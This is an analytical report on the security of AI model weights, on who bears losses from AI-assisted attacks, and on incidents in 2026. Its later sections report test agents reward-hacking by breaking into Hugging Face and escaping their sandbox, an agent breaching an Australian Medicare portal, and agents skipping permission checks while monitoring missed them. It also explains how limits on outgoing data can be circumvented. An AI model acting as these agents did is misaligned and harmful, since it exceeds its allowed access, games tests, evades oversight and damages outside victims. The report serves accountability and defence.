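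Anthropic disclosed this itself, but other companies may not do the same. The Takshashila Institution argues that a company that reports misuse risks a lower valuation, more regulatory attention and a damaged reputation, while competitors that stay silent go unpunished. It gives no figures. It also asks whether Anthropic would behave differently as a listed company. One early piece of evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company warned investors that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to Pazzanese. But a general warning about a technology is less awkward for a company than reporting a particular failure.

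To recover damages from a developer, a victim who has detected an attack would still have to find out which model the attacker used and how the attacker got it. The victim would then have to show that reasonable precautions would have kept the attacker from getting the model, and that the attack would have failed with some other model. If a thief runs stolen weights on private machines, the developer has no records that could help the victim. Even a victim who proves all this can't recover more than the developer owns.

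The developer would spend more on security even if it had to pay for the harm to others after only some thefts. Suppose that in the example it had to cover the full $100 billion after one theft in ten. Its expected cost per theft would rise to $15 billion, and it would spend about $340 million on security instead of $230 million. The expected loss to others would fall from $2 billion to about $670 million. Most of the benefit comes long before detection is perfect, again because of the logarithm.

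### How far private incentives go

Ladish estimates that developers' own incentives might be enough for level 3 on RAND's five-step security scale, and for level 4 at some companies. He does not expect those incentives to be enough for level 5, which means withstanding determined theft attempts by the most capable states. In early 2024, he put most leading companies between levels 2 and 3. He guessed that level 5 would take roughly a third of an AI company's budget, and cited a RAND estimate that some of the necessary research could take five years. A company that paid for level 5 alone would fall behind competitors that did not.

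His examples of successful thefts complicate the argument about incentives. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property in the F-35 fighter, and Chinese hackers still stole many of the designs by starting with less secure contractors. Chinese hackers also stole 22 million records related to American security clearances. The US government had strong reasons to protect both the designs and the records. Some things are hard to protect even when the owner bears much of the loss, so making AI developers pay for the harm would not guarantee that they could prevent it.

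The table shows what happens in the invented model when security becomes more or less expensive. Only k changes, while the losses and the initial risk of 20% stay the same.

| Cost of cutting the risk by 63% (k) | Whose losses count | Best spending | Risk of theft | Expected loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Developer's only | $78 million | 0.4% | $400 million |
| $20 million | Everyone's | $139 million | 0.02% | $19 million |
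| $100 million | Developer's only | $230 million | 2% | $2 billion |
| $100 million | Everyone's | $535 million | 0.1% | $95 million |
| $1 billion | Developer's only | Nothing extra | 20% | $20 billion |
| $1 billion | Everyone's | $3.0 billion | 1% | $950 million |

If security is expensive enough, a developer that considers only its own losses gives up on it, even though spending $3 billion would be well worthwhile for society. This resembles Ladish's worry about level 5.

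Brundage disagrees with "security doomers", by which he means people who think that developers cannot protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or could do so only by slowing research too much to be worthwhile. But he grants much of their case. Attackers need to succeed only once, and some have huge budgets. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about a billion dollars. A measure that halved the speed of a company's research would also be untenable while competitors are only months behind.

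To make stealing a model cost much more than building one, Brundage proposes that developers protect fewer things and protect them better. Keeping all research secret is probably too expensive, because a researcher can carry an idea to another company in their head. Weights are easier to protect because they fill a very large file and almost nobody needs direct access to it, even among the company's own researchers. Engineers can therefore let questions and answers in and out of a data centre while limiting how much data can leave and requiring several people to approve any transfer of the weights. Brundage compares this with the private keys that secure internet commerce, which billions of people depend on every day and which their owners routinely keep safe.

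He also argues that security can become cheaper. Companies and governments can share research, test each other's defences and publish designs that everyone can use. Some security tools, such as systems that let employees sign in once for all their software, also save time. Lowering the cost of security reduces the expected loss to others even if nobody detects a theft or wins a lawsuit. In the table, reducing k from $100 million to $20 million cuts that loss by 80%, while the developer spends only a third as much.

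This is a good reason not to treat theft as inevitable, but it depends partly on technology that was not ready. One of Brundage's two priorities was confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip is using it. He acknowledged that it did not yet work for commercial-size models. In July 2026, Rescorla noted that most commercial systems for verifying what such hardware is running could not resist an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

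Brundage also wants governments to pay for much of the security research because companies don't capture all of its benefits, which is another externality. He and Ladish disagree less than the title of his essay implies, since both think better security is feasible and that developers acting alone will provide too little of it.

### Who bears the losses from AI-assisted attacks now

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026. Its main finding, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), was that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers use software that lets an AI agent search for weaknesses and exploit them. Security professionals originally wrote such programs to test their clients' defences. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to attack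 the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. It found that the agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers but exploit no new kinds of weakness. They are also easy to detect, at least for now. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

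Japan has published more detailed figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, which publishes monthly counts in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a summary of recent leaks caused by unauthorised access. Companies filed 166 reports in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The total since April was 2,094, far more than the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year. These leaks exposed about 260 million records of personal data. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, points out that this is more than twice Japan's population, so many people must appear more than once.

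These losses fall on people who had no say in how any AI developer protects its models. The figures are weaker evidence of what caused the losses. The commission's summary does not mention AI, although *Double Trouble* says many of the breaches are thought to involve it. The counts are preliminary and leave out reports made through other ministries, including those from finance and telecommunications. When a contractor loses a client's data, both may report the same incident, so a few attacks on large contractors could account for much of the increase.

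An attack in November shows how large this effect could be. According to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press article, an attack on one service run by the company Plaid led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would account for more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October. The article also cites MM Research Institute, a private firm that counts cases differently. The firm found 52 breaches at providers of business cloud services in November, about a fifth of all the breaches it recorded. Until the summer, it had found fewer than ten a month.

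Neither country's figures show that a particular developer was at fault. The NCSC does not blame stolen weights. Developers deliberately published some of the models it describes, and the resellers may have used stolen accounts, false names or ordinary subscriptions. Software owners and service providers share responsibility if basic precautions would have stopped the attacks. Plaid's clients, for example, depended on Plaid's security much as outsiders depend on an AI developer's. The figures do show that the victims of AI-assisted attacks can be numerous and far removed from the companies that build the models, which is a premise of the externality argument.

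### Benefits to outsiders

People harmed when attackers use a model may also benefit when defenders use it. When a software company uses a model to find and fix a flaw, everyone who runs the software becomes safer, including people who never paid the model's developer. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, describes major suppliers fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in a month. Horne credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

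Attackers may still gain more than defenders for now. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, expects this in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Rescorla also thinks that attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time.

Security against theft and restrictions on access should be assessed separately. Protecting the weights may slow down the developer's researchers, but it takes little away from customers. Refusing customers a capability can leave their systems unrepaired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction prevents $200 million of expected damage to outsiders but also prevents repairs that would have saved them $300 million. The restriction makes outsiders $100 million worse off. A developer that considers only its own revenue and costs ignores both figures, so it may be too strict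 as easily as too lax.

Restrictions can also send customers elsewhere. If a careful developer refuses to help a hospital with its software, the hospital may turn to a less careful developer. Rescorla warns that an untrustworthy provider can misuse customers' data or design a model to give harmful answers, and argues that people need access to both hosted and open-weight models from developers they can trust.

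## Protecting weights and research secrets from theft

How much a developer should spend on security depends partly on what protection the money can buy. In May 2024, RAND published a framework, now widely used, that grades the protection of model weights by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked permanently by then. RAND cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

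### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and used their help to list 38 "attack vectors", or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. The researchers included a method only if someone had used it in a real attack, if several experts vouched that it had been used secretly, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely to work.

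The 38 methods fall into nine categories. Attackers can run malicious code on the developer's machines, obtain employees' credentials, break the system that checks credentials, or bypass it, such as by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. They can attack AI software or copy a model through its answers. They can eavesdrop or reach networks that have no internet connection, enter buildings, tamper with suppliers' products, and bribe, blackmail or plant employees. Defending well against one category gives a developer little protection against the others.

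The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and scored how likely each class was to succeed with each method, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, unless the method was meant to defeat a particular defence. Each class of attacker has a matching security level. The researchers assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it guards against, then adjusted the lists after more talks with experts.

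Eight attack methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for at least one of the two strongest. A company therefore can't reach the top security levels just by doing more of what keeps criminals out.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Restricted and logged access, a second proof of identity at login, regular software updates |
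| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, encryption, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, fewer people with access, approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, no other devices near the machines |
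| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Almost complete isolation of the networks that hold the weights |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Level 2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Level 3 covers both insiders and outside criminals because robust protection against either costs about the same. The measures only partly overlap, so a company that keeps criminal gangs out but trusts its own staff too much would fall short of level 3.

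The copy-resistant interfaces at level 3 are practical because most people who work with a model never need to see its weights. A researcher can fine-tune a model by sending training examples to a program that has access to the weights. The program updates the weights, runs the new version and returns its answers, but it has no command for copying the file. Keeping these programs few and simple leaves fewer mistakes for an attacker to exploit.

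Level 4 is meant to defend against operations that the top state agencies can each carry out more than 100 times a year. American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites. Level 5 is meant to defend against operations that even the most advanced states attempt only rarely. A state can reuse tools and infrastructure it has already built, so attacking an extra target costs it much less than the total cost of the attack.

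The levels are expert judgements, and the highest are the least certain. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed about what states can do, especially through physical access, spying and suppliers. RAND calls each score a "center of mass" of opinion instead of an average. It also suspects that it underestimates states, because many attacks never become public. RAND did not intend the lists of measures as a compliance standard, so two competent assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a company has reached level 3.

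### How a limit on outgoing data slows a thief

A limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are enormous and its answers are tiny. The time a thief needs to copy the weights over a network is

time = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

If the file is two terabytes, the thief would need less than half an hour to copy it over a fast connection of ten gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second. The table shows how much longer it would take if the developer limited the connection.

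| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| None (ten gigabits per second) | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 7.6 months |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years |

These limits still allow a model to serve many users. A token of English text is about four bytes, so a model writing 50 tokens per second for a user sends about 200 bytes per second. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second would let 500 people receive answers at the same time. The thief would have to share the connection with them. Using only a tenth of it to avoid disrupting the service, the thief would need more than six years to copy the file.

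Delaying theft can be nearly as good as preventing it because models quickly become outdated. Epoch AI found a lag of six or seven months before anyone could download a model with comparable cyber abilities. A thief who needed 7.6 months to copy the weights would therefore gain few cyber abilities that weren't already freely available, and the developer's security team would have had that long to notice the theft.

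The team might not notice, though. According to RAND, most of the advanced groups that break into networks go undiscovered for years. A thief could also shrink the file. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, and rounding to four bits reduces the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality. Copying it at 100 kilobytes per second would then take 58 days.

Theft is harder to prevent when a service is popular. If a million people receive answers at once, the developer needs 2,000 groups of machines that each serve 500 people. Together, these groups may send out 200 megabytes per second. A thief who controlled all of them and took a different piece of the file from each could copy the whole model in under three hours. So besides limiting each group's output, the developer has to keep an intruder in one group from reaching the others and monitor the total output.

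RAND wants the limit enforced in hardware because an intruder with administrator privileges could switch off a software limit. A hardware limit still can't stop an employee from carrying out a drive, or a thief from taking another copy from a site without the limit. It also does nothing against distillation, which uses only the answers the model is supposed to send. US security agencies say Chinese AI companies are distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

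### Why ideas are harder to protect than files

A data-transfer limit that delays the theft of a two-terabyte file by months would let a page of notes through in a fraction of a second. In July 2026, RAND extended its work to research secrets of this kind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. An example would be a way to train a model to the same standard with half the computing power.

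Algorithmic insights are valuable. According to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold improvement each year. If that rate still held, a thief who obtained a year's worth of a developer's ideas could train a model that would otherwise cost $300 million for a little over $100 million.

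A thief who stole only ideas would still have to pay that $100 million and find the chips, so stolen ideas and stolen weights are useful to different people. A criminal gang that wants to attack hospitals gains almost nothing from a better training method. A state with large data centres might prefer the method, because it would improve every model the state trains afterwards. Outsiders' losses from stolen ideas are therefore likely to come later and be harder to trace. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some insights might also make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain.

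Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but a research idea spreads through code, documents, chat messages, experimental results and people's memories. A thief may need only a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen. An employee can also give away an idea accidentally at a conference or over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 attack vectors in nine categories. The experts rated those that exploit people and weak internal procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

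The five insight security levels match the same five classes of attacker. They rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people or machines hold a complete secret. Levels 1 and 2 are good ordinary practice, including giving people only the information they need. At level 3, a company formally classifies its secrets, divides its network into separate zones, watches for disloyal employees and checks its suppliers. At levels 4 and 5, security resembles that of an intelligence agency. Researchers would work in isolated rooms shielded against electronic leaks, pass government-standard background checks, and accept restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

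A developer has to protect a model's weights before it adds measures to protect its research insights, because a thief with the weights can work out some of the ideas behind the model. But the weights and insights don't need the same level of security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. They do not recommend a level for any particular secret.

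This choice fits Brundage's view that developers should concentrate on weights because keeping all research secret costs too much. Strict secrecy would also stop researchers from checking each other's work. The strongest reason to protect some ideas anyway is that they may make up much of a developer's lead. A company could guard its latest weights perfectly and still lose that lead if a competitor learned how to make an equivalent model.

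### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale for the security of model weights. The newspaper relied on two people who knew the results, according to the Greek HuffPost article *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026). Companies at that level can usually keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government.

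Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on the record, telling the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report.

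Anthropic's objection is partly reasonable, because outsiders cannot see many of the measures at level 3, such as how many people can access the weights and whether the copying controls work. But an assessor without access can miss serious flaws as easily as strong controls, so the true level could be lower or higher than the assessor's estimate. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's, would be better able to judge.

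The dispute matters less for protection against states, because Anthropic had conceded that point in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the document, reports from its appendix on weight security that Anthropic's protections are designed to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The scope excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such attackers.

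That exclusion may also help explain a rating just below level 3. The number in Anthropic's own security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), does not come from RAND's scale. Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it was applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. In the same month, it amended a footnote in its safety framework, which had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so that the standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard without meeting RAND's.

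The August report lists ten measures Anthropic uses to protect weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, a ban on running unapproved programs, and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out its caveats about six of the ten without saying which six. This keeps a list of weak points from attackers, but readers also can't tell whether the limit on outgoing data has an important exception.

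Ladish put most leading companies between levels 2 and 3 in early 2024. If the new ratings are right, OpenAI and Anthropic have gained at most about one level since then, while their models have become far better at attacking software. Ladish also thought that companies' own incentives might be enough to reach level 3 but not level 5. The new ratings are consistent with that, although two companies are a small sample and we can't tell from the assessments why either company stopped at its current level.

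Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, for three reasons given in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Its models run in a growing number of data centres, and their operators' security varies. Better AI may also help attackers sooner than it helps defenders. Finally, theft becomes more attractive as developers check their customers more carefully and make distillation more difficult, because a model's abilities are then harder to obtain by other means. A developer that tightens its access rules may therefore need to improve its security at the same time.

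### Known breaches in 2026

On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights. A recorder could not have captured a file of that size, but it could have captured conversations, in which people share many research and business secrets. A limit on outgoing data would not have prevented this.

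In the same month, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

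The Cathedral intrusion is consistent with a company that guards its weights much better than its office systems. That is a sensible priority, but research ideas also accumulate in internal messages. The risk to Anthropic's research secrets depends on which messages the agents could read.

Earlier, in April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its API. They used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks they could reach Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks, and that Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip.

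None of the three incidents reached the weights. This is weak evidence that the extra protection around them works, because a successful theft by a state would probably stay secret. In two of the three cases, Anthropic's attackers were contractors whom an outsider reported or researchers who wanted publicity. A spy is unlikely to be exposed in either of these ways.

In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and screens off parts of its offices. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned that people with false identities had applied for jobs there and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined. These measures mostly defend against insiders, whom RAND's level 3 covers but Anthropic's own standard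 partly leaves out.

### What stronger security costs

In early 2024, Ladish guessed that level 5 security would take about a third of a company's budget. The share today depends on whether the cost of security grows with the company. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and a third of that would have been about $145 million. It now spends about $40 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. If level 5 still cost $145 million a year, it would take less than half a percent of that spending. If the cost had grown in proportion to spending, it would be more than $13 billion a year.

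A company has to design a secure interface or a better lock only once, but it needs guards, inspections and special hardware at every site. Large developers may therefore find high security more affordable than it looked in 2024, especially if they keep their most sensitive models in a few places.

Slower research may be the greater drawback of tighter security. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employee access, all of which could slow model development.

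How much that matters depends on the size of the delay. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a competitor that progresses at the same speed. If security measures slow the developer by 10%, it loses a little over a month of its lead each year, and the lead lasts five years. If they slow it by half, the lead is gone in a year. Developers could probably accept a 10% slowdown, but few would accept a 50% slowdown unless their competitors did the same. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much level 4 or level 5 security would slow a developer.

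More money also can't speed up some of the work. The research that RAND expected to take five years would finish in 2029 even if it had begun when RAND published its framework. Because buildings, background checks and supplier inspections take years to arrange, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to start planning them now if they may one day need the top security levels.

Companies may not be able to protect their weights and research secrets alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at levels 4 and 5 might require government help. Rosen wants the US government to give developers classified assessments of the threats they face and specialist expertise. Anthropic makes a similar point about safeguards, writing that it would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to make its models highly resistant to misuse by states.

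Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, is less patient and told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Her position is compatible with Rosen's. Developers can reduce the number of copies of their weights or of people with access to them without government help, and these are among the measures a company below level 3 still has to complete. Rosen's argument for government help is stronger for levels 4 and 5.

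### Whether level 5 is compatible with serving customers

The more isolated a model is, the harder it is to sell. A model kept in a sealed building with no outside connection might be safe from theft by even the most capable states, but no customer could use it.

A developer could try to isolate the weights, letting only text in and out through simple, specialised hardware. Brundage's comparison with the private keys that secure internet commerce supports this idea. But a key is tiny and is used in one fixed calculation, whereas a frontier model needs thousands of chips, complicated software and frequent updates, all of which an attacker could target.

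A model is harder to protect when it serves many users. In the invented example, a million simultaneous users required 2,000 groups of machines and enough outgoing network capacity for a thief to copy the whole model in hours. Many of the machines would be in other companies' data centres, where the developer doesn't control the guards, the repairs or the staff. Level 5 security therefore looks out of reach for at least several years for a model that serves the general public, though it is more plausible for a model with a few hundred users at one site.

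### Protecting unreleased models first

A developer that can't protect every model to the same standard could start with the newest one, before any customer has access. If 500 employees at a time use the model from a single site, the developer needs one limit of 100 kilobytes per second instead of 2,000, and a thief can't speed up the copying by collecting pieces from elsewhere. The developer also loses no sales by isolating a model it isn't selling yet.

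AI Frontiers argues that this is the kind of model a state would have to steal to match the leading developers. Outsiders have also had no time to prepare for its abilities. An attacker who stole Mythos Preview in the six weeks before Anthropic announced it would have had its cyber abilities before the partners in Project Glasswing could use them to repair software.

The main objection to isolating the newest models is that it would slow the research that keeps developers ahead. Developers use these models to speed up that research, and an agent that writes code and runs experiments is more useful when it can reach many internal systems.

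Agents with wide access are also a new kind of insider. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered none of these agents, so the company learned of the problem only from the deletions. It believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but it has no monitoring records to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of such machines.

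Nobody stole anything in that case, but a thief who took over such an agent would have started inside the defences, with an employee's access and no one watching. A developer that wants to protect an unreleased model therefore has to restrict its own agents as well as its staff. These restrictions hinder research more than you would expect from RAND's 2024 framework, which was written mainly with human attackers in mind.

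Strong protection for an unreleased model also lasts only until the developer begins to sell it. Copies of the weights then have to go to many data centres, and they are only as secure as the weakest of them. The protection therefore benefits outsiders only by giving them time before release. If the model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a few months may be long enough to repair many of the most important systems, provided that the developer warns their owners.

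## Damage to outsiders during internal testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's own machines, and the incident involved neither a stolen model nor misuse by a customer. The model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release.

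### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face itself detected the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company uses language models to sort through warnings from its security software, and a combination of these warnings revealed the intruder. Over a weekend, the intruder had collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. The company concluded that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know whose agents they were or which model they used.

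The agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that much of this happened within 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets on its site. Tampering with these could have spread the damage to everyone who downloaded them.

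Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what had happened. They first tried leading hosted models, but safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands, and this slowed the investigation. The attacking agents had worked without OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards, which are broadly similar to the ones that blocked the staff. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

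### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and from the company's other systems. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI concluded in a technical report that the agents had tried to cheat on the test. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to look for them. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the models had learned to persist for a long time. Constantin adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging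 Face, but OpenAI chose the tasks, the training and the sandbox, so its decisions affected the harm.

OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as the dates in its report show.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices such access around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the cyber test, but staff on call decide that it can continue |
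| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service and shut the service down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents in the cyber tests reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
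| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test, find the connection and tell Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. A developer's monitoring mostly covers its own computers, so it may miss damage to outside systems.

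### Who paid for the investigation and repairs

Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which passed some of the work on to them. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

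OpenAI had large costs of its own. The agents had read 956 stored secrets inside the company, and OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure, hire outside investigators and stop all work on the prototype. These costs gave OpenAI a strong private reason to prevent a repeat, but its spending did not cover the work at Hugging Face. As of 27 July, Hugging Face had asked for $100 million worth of computing and the agents' complete records, and OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face did not state its costs in its first disclosure, so its demand is hard to compare with the damage.

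The records matter because a victim sees only what happened on its own machines. By late July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, about six weeks after the intrusion.

### The Australian Medicare portal

An earlier break-in took much longer to come to light. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards typical of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved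 public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the agent reached four Australian government systems in all.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

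The government was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. But the flaw was still there when staff tested for it in mid-September. Anyone else who found it during the summer could have used it, so the weeks OpenAI spent finishing its investigation left the portal exposed.

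### Other published cases

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes several. Agents used other developers' keys, found online, to get data from the US Census Bureau. Another model published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe such activity the company has identified from its models.

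Nineteen cases among billions of runs is a tiny proportion, but the number is probably a minimum, because OpenAI searched its own records, may have missed some cases, and decided what to publish. Anthropic has also admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

### The testing dilemma

A cyber test has to let the model attack something, so the model may escape during the test, as OpenAI's did in July. But a developer that skips the test may unknowingly release a dangerous model, and criminals may be the first to discover what it can do. The danger of testing is greatest when the model turns out to be more capable than expected, which is also when the test is most useful.

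OpenAI's experience suggests that developers can avoid much of this risk. For a fair test, they must switch off refusals and filters, which lower the score, but they can keep running software that only watches the agent and stops it if it attacks a real system. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Stopping an agent that has left the test to look for answers does not spoil the measurement, because cheating already makes the score worthless.

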